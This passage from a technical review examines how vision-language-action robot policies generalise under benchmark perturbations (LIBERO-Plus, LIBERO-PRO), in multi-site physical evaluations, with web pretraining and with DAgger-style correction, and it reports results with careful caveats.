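| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
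| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background and surfaces | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |

Averaged over all ten models, a new camera viewpoint lowered the success rate by 62 percentage points, a new arm pose by 60 and a new background by 23. As with Xie and colleagues' robot, camera changes were among the hardest to handle and background changes among the easiest. Table texture fits this pattern less well. LIBERO-Plus counts it as part of the background, and most models' success rates fell little when the background changed, but a new table texture lowered the wheeled robot's success rate by 39 points.

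Fei and colleagues describe these as falls from 95% to below 30% under "modest perturbations", but some of the changes are larger than that phrase suggests. The test turns the camera by 2 to 10 degrees in some cases, while in others it moves the camera up to twice as far away or swings it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. A person would still manage the task from those positions.

The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its view of the object changes less when the scene camera moves. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

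In the object layout test, adding unfamiliar objects to the table reduced several models' performance only slightly, but moving the target object reduced it much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually is rather than how to find it.

#### Do the models follow instructions?

Rewording the instruction lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points, less than any other change except a new background. The effect may have been smaller because the models made little use of the instruction, rather than because they understood language well. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success hardly changed on the Object tasks and fell substantially only on the long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the model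 tended to carry out the original task.

This is the shortcut from the example of the two benches. But the claim in the paper's abstract that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely" is too strong for the group as a whole. π0 lost 33 percentage points when the wording changed, whereas a model that ignored language completely would have lost nothing. Its behavior therefore depends on the words, although it doesn't reliably follow their meaning.

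#### Several changes at once

A new room usually brings new lighting, a new table and a new camera position together. The two studies disagree about the effect of such combined changes. In Factor World, Xie and colleagues found that for 16 of 21 pairs of changes, the success rate with both changes was within 6% of the rate with the harder change alone. On their physical robot, the success rate was 52.8% with a new table texture and 50.0% with both a new texture and unfamiliar objects.

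Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of six changes, with 2,000 attempts per condition. They report a covariance, which is negative when

$$s_{AB}\,s_{0}<s_{A}\,s_{B}$$

Here $s_0$ is the success rate with no change, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the rates with one change each, and $s_{AB}$ is the rate with both. Suppose a policy succeeds 100% of the time in the familiar scene, 60% with a new camera position and 90% with new lighting. With both changes, it would succeed about 60% of the time if Xie and colleagues' pattern held, and 54% if each change removed the same share of successes as it does alone. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values, which would put the rate below 54%. The studies used different models, simulators and sizes of change, so either pattern may be typical. A developer who uses single-change tests to predict how a policy will perform in a new room could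 therefore be too optimistic.

### LIBERO-PRO and a fault in its instructions

LIBERO-PRO changes the appearance or position of objects, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues used it to test OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 (a successor to π0 trained on more varied data). Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original LIBERO benchmark fell to 0% in some of these tests.

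The table averages results across the four groups of tasks, using the benchmark's public leaderboard as reproduced in *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026). The last column is for the paper's own model, which was trained on rearranged scenes.

| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appearance | 93% | 91% | 96% | 72% |
| Object positions | 0% | 0% | 21% | 59% |
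| Wording | 97% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 52% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% | 86% |

Zhou and colleagues also describe an attempt in which they told the robot to put the salad dressing in the basket, but had replaced the dressing with a tin of alphabet soup. The robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing and put nothing in its place, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. The robot moved in almost the same way when they replaced the instruction with a string such as "fdsgfdsgsd".

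These attempts show that the policy reached without first checking whether the object was there. It is less clear what the policy should have done instead, because no demonstration showed an expert declining an impossible request. Similarly, no driving demonstration in CARLA showed an expert waiting at a completely blocked road.

#### What the fault affects

Singh and Kanjilal, writing in November 2026, point to a fault in how people run two of the tests. LIBERO-PRO stores the changed instruction inside each task file, but the usual software reads the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. The policy then receives the old instruction, with different consequences for each test:

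- In the wording test, the policy never sees the new wording. The test merely repeats the ordinary one, and a high score says nothing about paraphrases.
- In the task test, the software checks for the new goal but tells the policy the old one. A policy that follows its instruction perfectly fails.

A user on the benchmark's code page re-tested π0.5 with the correct instructions. Its score rose from 4% to 26% on the task test and stayed at 96% on the wording test. The near-zero leaderboard score for new tasks therefore probably understates π0.5's ability, though 26% is still a very large fall. Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat this test, and they could not establish which instructions were used for each leaderboard entry. It is still unknown how OpenVLA and π0 would perform on new tasks with the correct instructions.

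The fault does not affect the position test or the tests that replaced or removed the salad dressing, because none of them changes the instruction. Singh and Kanjilal also ran the position test on π0.5, using the Object tasks. It succeeded in all 200 ordinary attempts and in 19.5% of those where objects had swapped places, close to the 17% on the leaderboard. The sharp drop in success when objects move is therefore the best-supported result from LIBERO-PRO. The result with the meaningless instruction is more doubtful, because if Zhou and colleagues' software read the file name, the policy would have received the normal instruction. Fei and colleagues' blank-instruction test supports a similar conclusion for OpenVLA-OFT without depending on LIBERO-PRO's files.

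#### How far the object can move

LIBERO-PRO also has files that move the target object in steps of 7 centimetres. Singh and Kanjilal ran both models on them, with 200 attempts at each distance. The table shows results for shifts along one axis of the tabletop.

| Target moved by | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 60% | 88% |
| 21 cm | 40% | 91% |
| 28 cm | 11% | 87% |
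| 35 cm | 0% | 45% |

Zhou and colleagues had published a similar curve, on which OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 14 centimetres. The gradual decline of π0.5 suggests that it partly adjusts to the object's position, but only over a limited distance.

With a shift of 35 centimetres, half of the attempts are impossible because the object starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. RageVLA succeeded in 83% of the possible attempts, and π0.5 still succeeded in none. RageVLA had more trouble with shifts along the other axis, where its success rate fell to 55% of the possible attempts at 28 centimetres.

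### Training on rearranged scenes

RageVLA's developers started from LIBERO's own demonstrations and used software to produce new ones in which everything stands somewhere else. They cut each demonstration into phases, such as approaching the bottle or placing it in the basket, and attach each phase to the object it concerns. If $T$ stands for a position and orientation, and a tilde marks the new scene, the new path of the gripper is

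$$\tilde T_{\text{gripper}}=\tilde T_{\text{object}}\,T_{\text{object}}^{-1}\,T_{\text{gripper}}$$

The product $T_{\text{object}}^{-1}T_{\text{gripper}}$ gives the gripper's position and orientation relative to the object. Multiplying the object's new position and orientation by this product puts the gripper in the same place relative to the object as before. If the gripper was 5 centimetres above a bottle and the software moves the bottle 20 centimetres and turns it, the new path again passes 5 centimetres above the bottle, with the gripper turned to match. The software joins the phases, runs the result in the simulator and keeps it only if the task succeeds. It also moves tasks to other tables and rooms, and a language model rewrites the instructions. This process produced 132,610 training examples from 6,500 human demonstrations.

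A separate network, trained on the simulator's exact labels, helps the policy by finding each object in the image and listing its name and position. To check that the policy uses this list, Singh and Kanjilal assigned each object in it another object's position and left the camera images unchanged. Success on the ordinary Object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, whereas a policy that replayed memorised movements would have kept succeeding.

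RageVLA learned to cope with the kinds of change its training contained. The software never changed colours or textures, however, and RageVLA did worse than the older models when objects looked different. Its results come from a single training run in simulation, and the object finder recognises only LIBERO's objects. Because π0.5 learned from the original demonstrations, the comparison doesn't show how much of RageVLA's advantage comes from the new data and how much from the object list.

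Fei and colleagues isolated the effect of training data by keeping the model and changing only the data. They trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its total score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a changed camera viewpoint, its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so including other viewpoints in the recordings mostly removed a drop that had looked like a basic failure of spatial understanding. When the arm's starting pose changed, the score improved much less, from 21.7% to 30.3%.

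### LIBERO-Plus scores in late 2026

Other developers have since improved on the 2025 scores without training on altered scenes. The finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark has 10,030 variants, each attempted once, so random variation between attempts alone changes an overall score by less than one percentage point.

The new results come from the models' developers. In *PAIR*, Feng, Sun and Li (2026) added a training step that ties what a model sees more closely to the structure of the expert's movements. *Leap-VLA* (2026) and *PLaW-VLA* (2026) each present a model named after the paper, and *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents one called FLOWMEM. *RoboSeed* (2026) tests a model called ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the highest total of the group.

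| Model | Total | Altered scenes in training? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 69.6% | No |
| OpenVLA-OFT after further training (2025) | 79.5% | Yes |
| VLA-Adapter with PAIR | 64.2% | No |
| Leap-VLA | 69.2% | No |
| PLaW-VLA | 72.7% | No |
| FLOWMEM | 77.3% | No |
| ABot-M0 | 80.0% | No |
| ΔWAM | 87.8% | Unclear |

*ΔWAM* describes its training data as "the official demonstrations", which could mean either LIBERO's original recordings or the altered ones that Fei and colleagues released. Because of this ambiguity, its score can't be counted as zero-shot.

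ABot-M0, which trained only on ordinary scenes, performs about as well on altered ones as OpenVLA-OFT did after training on altered scenes. Its success rate falls from 96.8% on LIBERO's ordinary scenes to 80.0% on the altered ones in LIBERO-Plus, a drop of about 17 percentage points. When OpenVLA-OFT had also trained only on ordinary scenes, its rate dropped by about 28 points. The gap between performance on ordinary and altered scenes is therefore shrinking, at least on this benchmark.

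The models have very different weaknesses that their totals don't show. FLOWMEM succeeds 88.4% of the time with a new camera viewpoint but 36.6% with a new arm pose. For PLaW-VLA, the rates are 41.5% and 73.5%. Leap-VLA does fairly well on both, at 77.2% and 68.4%, but has a lower total than either of the other two models. Its success rate falls from 80.4% on the easiest of the benchmark's five levels to 53.3% on the hardest. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a method that made a model much less sensitive to visual changes but did not solve its problems with wording and arm pose.

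Some improvements are small. PAIR raised the score of the model it was added to from 59.1% to 64.2%. The gain is real, since scores varied by only 0.4 points when the training was repeated three times, but the model still fails more than a third of the variants.

### Physical robots in unfamiliar rooms

All the LIBERO results come from one simulator. Tests on physical robots are slower and are usually done in the laboratory that built the policy. Two large projects have instead sent the same policies to many places and asked people there to invent the tasks.

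Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) compared seven policies in *RoboArena*, working with seven universities that own the same kind of robot, a Franka arm on a movable table. Evaluators arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. They scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and said which policy they preferred. They did this for 612 tasks, then ran the other five policies on the same tasks, for a total of 4,284 attempts. Each policy had one attempt per task, so the results describe performance across many situations but are weak evidence about any single one.

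The policies coped with varied viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds, which Atreya and colleagues list as a main strength. This contrasts with the camera results from LIBERO-Plus, probably because these policies learned from DROID, the robot dataset designed for variety, while LIBERO's demonstrations use a fixed camera. Failures depended more on the task. The policies did best at picking up, pushing and simple opening and closing. They often made only partial movements or froze when folding cloth, wiping, scooping, aligning things precisely or doing tasks with several steps.

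Evaluators could change everything at once, so RoboArena can't measure the effect of a camera or a table separately. But it ranked the policies more accurately than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. Atreya and colleagues judged accuracy against the average progress of every policy on every task.

#### RoboColosseum

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 124 sites, including offices, homes, libraries, food courts and factories. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators made 5,699 blinded comparisons of five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI models on four kinds of robot. None of the models had further training for the tasks. The operators also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10.

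Across all the models, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. Average progress fell from 56.6% to 3.5%, so on the hardest tasks the robots mostly failed near the beginning. Nguyen and colleagues also grouped the tasks into six categories, such as picking and placing or handling cloth, and no model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category.

Lin and colleagues' policies succeeded far more often in new places than those tested in RoboColosseum, but each was trained and tested on a single task. Many attempts in RoboColosseum combined a held-out environment with a task that nobody had demonstrated, so unfamiliar rooms alone can't explain the low scores.

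Since almost every task was different, a policy could also look weak because it happened to get hard tasks. Nguyen and colleagues corrected for this by estimating an ability $\theta$ for each policy and a difficulty $\beta$ for each task:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A policy whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one that is two units more able has an 88% chance. If both policies in a comparison fail, the estimate of the task's difficulty goes up.

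To test how much the ranking depended on the choice of sites, the researchers split the sites into random halves and ranked the policies on each half. For the Franka arm and a two-armed robot, the two rankings put about 85% of the pairs of policies in the same order. For the cheapest arm, the SO-101, the figure was 59%, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

Some of RoboArena's authors helped to build the strongest policy it tested, a version of π0. Some of RoboColosseum's helped to build MolmoAct2, which did best of the five vision-language-action models in all six categories. These ties could bias the results, but hiding the policies' names from the evaluators reduces that risk.

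#### The same models after local training

RoboColosseum also tested the models after giving them 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded on the same robot and in the same place as the test. Each robot had five tasks, and each model made 25 attempts per task. The figures are average success rates with their standard errors, which indicate how much the averages could vary by chance.

| Robot | Best model | Weakest model |
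|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm | 82.4% ± 3.2 | 36.8% ± 3.8 |
| Franka arm | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 16.0% ± 1.6 |
| Two-armed robot | 93.6% ± 2.0 | 20.0% ± 2.6 |
| Humanoid | 0% | 0% |

The 20.0% partly reflects a safety decision, because operators stopped that model after nine attempts at the microwave task and scored the task as zero. On the humanoid, each model failed all 125 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.4%.

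Local demonstrations can evidently make a policy reliable on some robots, but success varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker away in 88% of attempts. MolmoAct2 also brought a laptop lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only 7.

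The models' zero-shot performance, measured before any training on local demonstrations, was a poor guide to their performance after that training. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five vision-language-action models before training and first afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the two rankings were based on different tasks and different starting versions of the models, so the change doesn't show that adapting well and generalising well are separate abilities. Still, a laboratory choosing a model to train on its own demonstrations can't rely on a zero-shot ranking.

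## What pretraining on images and text adds

Most of the robot policies in these tests began as *vision-language models*, networks trained on images and text from the web. Their developers then trained them to output actions. A robot's demonstrations may not include a colander, but the web has many captioned pictures of colanders, so the robot might still be able to find one.

### From captions to movements

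Building a vision-language-action model takes four steps:

1. Train a network on web images and text. It splits each image into patches and each text into tokens, converts both into lists of numbers, and learns to predict the next token.
2. Feed the network a robot's camera images, its joint positions and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink".
3. Give the network a way to output movements as well as words.
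4. Train it on demonstrations by behaviour cloning.

The simpler of two common ways to output movements is to divide the range of each joint into small intervals and assign a token to each interval, so the model generates a movement one token at a time, as it does a sentence. This is slow. π0.5 controls 18 or 19 quantities 50 times a second, so one second of movement would take at least 900 tokens. Compression reduces that number, but *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of π0 with compressed movement tokens still needed about 750 milliseconds to compute one second of movement.

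The alternative is an *action expert*, a smaller network that reads the larger one's internal activity and produces a whole action chunk at once. It learns by removing noise. If $a$ is the demonstrated chunk and $\omega$ is random noise, training mixes the two,

$$a^{\tau}=\tau a+(1-\tau)\,\omega$$

with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the expert learns to predict $\omega-a$ from the mixture. Suppose the demonstrated action is 10 and the noise is 2. Halfway between them the mixture is 6 and the correct prediction is −8. Subtracting half of −8 from 6 gives 10, the demonstrated action. When the robot acts, the expert starts from pure noise and removes a tenth of the predicted difference in each of ten steps.

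### Recognising an object and handling it

Pretraining can help a robot identify an object without helping it pick the object up, because captions contain no joint angles. Gao and colleagues point out in their *Physical AI* survey that a network can mark exactly which pixels belong to an object, or detect its handle, without identifying a grip that would work. The object's weight and friction also can't be determined with certainty from an image.

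The design of π0.5 makes this division explicit. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the model's output as a product of two probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a,\hat\ell\mid o,\ell)=\pi_\theta(\hat\ell\mid o,\ell)\;\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\hat\ell)$$

Here $o$ is the observation and $\ell$ is the overall instruction, such as "put away the dishes". The model writes a subtask $\hat\ell$, such as "pick up the plate", then chooses the action chunk $a$ for that subtask. Web data contains a lot about how to identify a plate and what people do with plates, but only robot data shows how to move the arm. A model can therefore correctly output "open the drawer" and still fail to open it. Black and colleagues list unfamiliar drawer handles among π0.5's persistent problems.

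### How training on actions erodes earlier knowledge

Training on actions can also damage what the network learned from the web. To correct an error, the training software works backwards through the network and adjusts every weight that contributed to it. A new action expert starts with random weights, so the adjustments it passes back to the pretrained weights are unreliable at first. Driess and colleagues suspect that this is why π0 often fails to follow instructions. In one test, they told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

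Freezing the pretrained weights and training only the new ones does not solve the problem. A model trained this way scored 0% at folding shirts, because a network trained only on web data does not represent the information a robot needs to control its arms.

Driess and colleagues instead trained both parts at once but kept their errors apart. The loss, slightly simplified, is

$$-\sum_{j}\log p_\theta(y_j)\;+\;\big\lVert \omega-a-f_\theta(a^{\tau})\big\rVert^{2}$$

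The first term trains the pretrained network to predict tokens $y_j$, which include both ordinary words and compressed actions. The second trains the action expert $f_\theta$. The expert takes the pretrained network's activity as input, but the expert's errors do not change that network's weights. The pretrained network still learns about movement by predicting the action tokens. After training, the robot's actions come only from the fast expert. The training data also includes web images and text, so the pretrained network continues to train on its earlier tasks.

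π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. In a kitchen absent from the training data, the protected model also followed instructions better than versions without the block. But blocking errors is not the only thing that works. When Driess and colleagues removed the block and kept the web data, the model still followed instructions well at the table. On a set of tasks with the DROID robot setup, the protected model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of 0.09, which is too close to call.

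These experiments are indirect evidence of lost knowledge, because they measured whether the robot went for the right object, not whether the network could still answer questions about images. The game model GameScaling is more direct evidence, since its score on ordinary text problems collapsed after training on gameplay. Driess and colleagues add that their model still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of correlations in the robot data. Protecting the pretrained weights doesn't remove such correlations from the demonstrations, so the model can still learn to rely on them.

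### π0.5 in unseen homes

Physical Intelligence, which developed π0, built π0.5 to work in homes that were not in its training data. The most relevant data was about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources. The table lists those sources and shows what happened when Black and colleagues left each one out.

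| Data | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Fixed robot arms in many homes | Significantly worse at chores and at following instructions |
| Many kinds of robot in laboratories | Significantly worse at chores and at following instructions |
| Web images with captions, questions and object locations | No significant change at chores, but significantly worse with unfamiliar kinds of object and at choosing subtasks |
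| Labels that divide long tasks into subtasks | Significantly worse at chores |
| People's step-by-step verbal instructions to a robot | Significantly worse at choosing subtasks |

The web data mainly helped the robot recognise objects and decide what to do next, while its skill at the chores depended on data from other robots. One would expect this division from the formula. However, every version started from a network already trained on web data, so the comparison measures the effect of continuing to train on web data, not of pretraining as a whole.

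GPT-4 did worst of all the methods Black and colleagues tried for choosing subtasks, even with a list of common subtasks to pick from. It was much more general than π0.5 but had no training on robot data. Later general models may well do better.

In their most realistic test, Black and colleagues took the robots to three homes that were not in the training data and gave them jobs such as putting dishes in the sink or laundry in a basket. Each job took about two to five minutes and was scored by roughly the percentage of its steps that the robot completed. The robots succeeded consistently at a variety of tasks in each home. This test involved the third degree of novelty, a held-out environment, but the kinds of task were familiar.

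#### More homes in the training data

Black and colleagues also varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104, keeping the number of distinct training examples the same so that the amount of data wouldn't affect the comparison. Average performance on four chores in mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model performed about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves.

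Nearly closing the gap depended on pretraining with data from other sources. Two more models skipped this pretraining and learned only from recordings of mobile robots, one in the 104 locations and the other in the test homes, and both did much worse. Mobile-robot recordings were therefore not enough by themselves, even when they came from the test homes.

Training in more locations also helped the robot pick up the object named in the instruction. Performance improved faster for new examples of familiar kinds of object than for unfamiliar kinds. Even so, the robot running the finished model sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away, or couldn't see a spill because its arm was in the way.

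### The 2026 successors

Physical Intelligence added memory to its models in March 2026, for tasks longer than ten minutes, and released π0.7 in April. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes two main changes to the policy's input.

Labelling recordings by how well the task was done lets the policy learn from poor ones. Ordinary behaviour cloning copies clumsy demonstrations as readily as good ones. For π0.7, each recording is labelled with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, its prompt specifies quality 5, high speed and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested this on folding laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the recordings. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings with labels, but could decline when the labels were left out.

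The other change is to give the policy a picture of the goal. A separate model, pretrained on web images, generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and the policy produces the movement that leads there. In the recordings, robots moved food from the fridge to the microwave but never from the microwave to the fridge. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, the generated images were critical to success. Pretraining on images can therefore help with movements as well as names, because the generated image shows where the hand and the object should end up.

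Success rates were often above 90% on tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its laundry recordings came from other robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who controlled the arms remotely and had also never folded shirts with them before.

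Long new tasks were harder for π0.7. It failed when simply told to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but succeeded when a person gave it one step at a time. Ai and colleagues then used these step-by-step instructions to train a model to supply the steps, and the robot did about as well with the model as with the person.

Variety in the robot data mattered here too. On short new tasks, leaving out the most varied fifth of that data hurt performance much more than leaving out a random fifth. Ai and colleagues caution that their dataset is so large that they can't be certain which tasks are new. For instance, similar kitchen appliances appear in their videos of people and in outside robot data.

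### A reasoning model that learns without demonstrations

All these models learned their movements largely from recordings. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used no recordings. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that reasons in words before it answers, by reinforcement learning in simulation.

In each round, the model receives camera images and the position of the gripper. It reasons about the task and outputs how far to move and turn the gripper, in centimetres and radians. Conventional software calculates the joint angles and carries out the move. The model receives new images only after the move is finished.

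The only reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 for failing. The model makes eight attempts from the same starting state, and each attempt $i$ gets a score

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward. If two of the eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning and actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight fail, there is nothing to learn from. Tang and colleagues therefore began with three groups of LIBERO tasks on which the model already succeeded about 2% of the time. They added the longer LIBERO-10 tasks once it had begun to succeed at some of those, and later two tasks from another simulator, RoboDojo.

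Success on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. The model's success on the long tasks rose from 0.4% to 39.0% before it had any training on them. The next table compares the version trained only on LIBERO with π0.5, which was fine-tuned on LIBERO's demonstrations. Tang and colleagues took the figures for π0.5 from earlier work.

| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
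| LIBERO-Plus, all changes | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO, instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects restyled | 96.0% | 60.2% |

π0.5 does better wherever the demonstrated movement is still the right one, and the reasoning model does better wherever the movement has to change. The most dramatic row is also the least reliable. The 0.75% comes from Zhou and colleagues' original tests, in which π0.5 may have received the old instruction because of the file-name fault. With the 26% from the corrected re-test, its average over the four LIBERO-PRO tests would be about 60%, against 62% for the reasoning model, instead of the published 53%. The result with swapped objects does not depend on the instruction and still favours the reasoning model by 37 percentage points.

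Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about the task instead of imitating demonstrations. The models also differ in their starting network, how they control the arm and how long they take to respond, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference. Reasoning clearly contributes to performance on ordinary LIBERO, where the model's success fell to 21.9% when it reasoned for less than a third as long.

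This kind of training also seems to preserve earlier knowledge. On nine tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and image understanding, the average score fell only from 81.6 to 81.5.

#### Other robots and harder tasks

RoboLab-120, a third simulator, has 120 tasks that were new to the reasoning model. After training on both LIBERO and RoboDojo, the model succeeded 37.3% of the time, compared with 28.0% for a version of π0.5 trained on DROID and 36.8% for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, another specialised robot policy. On the most complex tasks, however, the reasoning model succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 25.3% for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy.

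Tang and colleagues then tested the model on a physical two-armed robot that appeared in none of its training. The model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, and the original Qwen model succeeded in none. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The trials also used the two kinds of task that the model had been trained on in RoboDojo, picking up an object and pushing blocks into a row. The version trained only on LIBERO had been trained on neither kind of task and succeeded in 7 trials.

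The model's skill is still narrow. On the full RoboDojo benchmark, it succeeded in 21 of 540 attempts, and 15 of those successes were on the two tasks it had trained on. In 370 attempts, it ran out of room for its record of images and reasoning before finishing, so many of these failures were due more to the tasks' length than to their novelty.

### Joint control and speed

Tang and colleagues' model never sets a joint angle itself. This may be important, because Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller.

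Speed is another limit. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) notes that language models take long pauses between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems. Tang and colleagues' model takes about 4.3 seconds to reason before each move, even on very fast hardware. This delay is acceptable for picking up a stapler but too long for catching a falling one.

### Why pretrained models can still be brittle

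π0.5 did about as well in new homes as a model trained in them, yet its LIBERO version succeeded only a fifth of the time when objects swapped places. The most likely reason is the last stage of training. For the homes, that stage included robots working in about 100 different places. For LIBERO, the objects stood in nearly the same positions every time, so the model could succeed by learning where to reach. The two tests also differ in other ways, since one used physical robots and gave credit for partial progress. But Xing and colleagues saw the same thing happen to π0 under controlled conditions, when it picked up a camera shortcut during fine-tuning despite its broad earlier training.

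Narrow robot data also explains why a model can fail to use the language ability it gained in pretraining, as in the example of the two benches. Similarly, on LIBERO-Plus, leaving the instructions blank made little difference to OpenVLA-OFT's performance in some cases.

Success also depends on whether the new situation requires a new movement. SIMA 2 could walk to an unfamiliar-looking campfire in a held-out game because it only had to recognise something new, and the keys for walking were much the same as in its training games. SimLingo, the language-based driver, lost 24 percentage points on Fail2Drive, where some routes required manoeuvres that none of the demonstrations included.

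The failures on Tang and colleagues' physical robot fit this pattern. The two trained versions of their model failed 35 trials in total, and the robot picked up the wrong object in only one of those trials. Much more often, it ran out of time, knocked the object over or left the blocks out of line. An air pump fell over in all six attempts to lift it, including those by the original Qwen model.

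## Letting the policy practise and be corrected

In Super Mario Bros., a skilled player jumps well before reaching an obstacle. A policy cloned from such play sometimes jumps too late and ends up pressed against the obstacle. It then stays there, because no demonstration shows how to get away. Ross and colleagues found that this was one reason their cloned Mario did badly, and that more demonstrations of the same kind didn't help. In their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the expert says what to do in the situations that the policy gets into.

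### How DAgger works

1. The expert performs the task, and behaviour cloning trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. For every situation the policy reached, the expert supplies the right action. This label goes into the data but doesn't change what happens in the run.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and training produces a new policy from the whole collection.
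5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and a validation test picks the best of the resulting policies.

On the racing track where the cloned policy kept falling off, each round added one lap of training data, about 1,000 labelled images. The policy almost never fell off after five rounds, and never did after 15.

The first policies are poor and may spend much of a run in places that a better policy would never reach. DAgger can therefore let the expert take some steps in early rounds, for example half in the second round and a quarter in the third. In Mario, the policy trained this way travelled slightly further, averaging 3,030 units instead of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 units long.

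### What the guarantee covers

A policy's extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the damage from one mistake, provided that $\varepsilon$ is its error rate in the situations it brings about itself. DAgger collects those situations. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, at least one of its policies $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^{*})+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

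Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the data collected in $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task. With $u=3$, $\varepsilon_N=0.001$ and 1,000 steps, the middle term is 3, while the general limit for behaviour cloning with the same error rate is 1,000.

The proof treats each round as a test in which a policy trained on all the earlier rounds runs in the environment and meets situations that it caused but has not trained on. Over many rounds, the policies' average error in these tests approaches the error of the best single policy on all the rounds together. At least one of the policies must do no worse than this average, so that policy has a low error rate in the situations it causes.

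The proof only holds if the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. The linear formulas in the racing experiment meet this condition, but neural networks generally don't. The guarantee is also weak if no available policy can match the expert in all the collected situations, because $\varepsilon_N$ is then large.

Every term in the formula refers to situations that come up during practice. If all the rounds take place on one track, the guarantee doesn't apply to any other track. The Mario policy practised on randomly generated stages and did well on further stages from the same generator, but those were only new layouts of a familiar game. An expert could also label the policy's driving in a new town, but the town would then no longer be held out.

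DAgger also needs an expert to be available throughout training. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* by having the policy look up similar recorded situations each time it acts. This improved on plain behaviour cloning by 15% to 46%, but the policy can look up only what the expert recorded.

### Taking over the controls

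Labelling is awkward because the person has to steer a car that doesn't respond, and on a real road it would mean letting a half-trained policy drive. In a more practical variant, a person watches the policy and takes over when it goes wrong. The recording then shows a situation the policy caused and how to recover from it.

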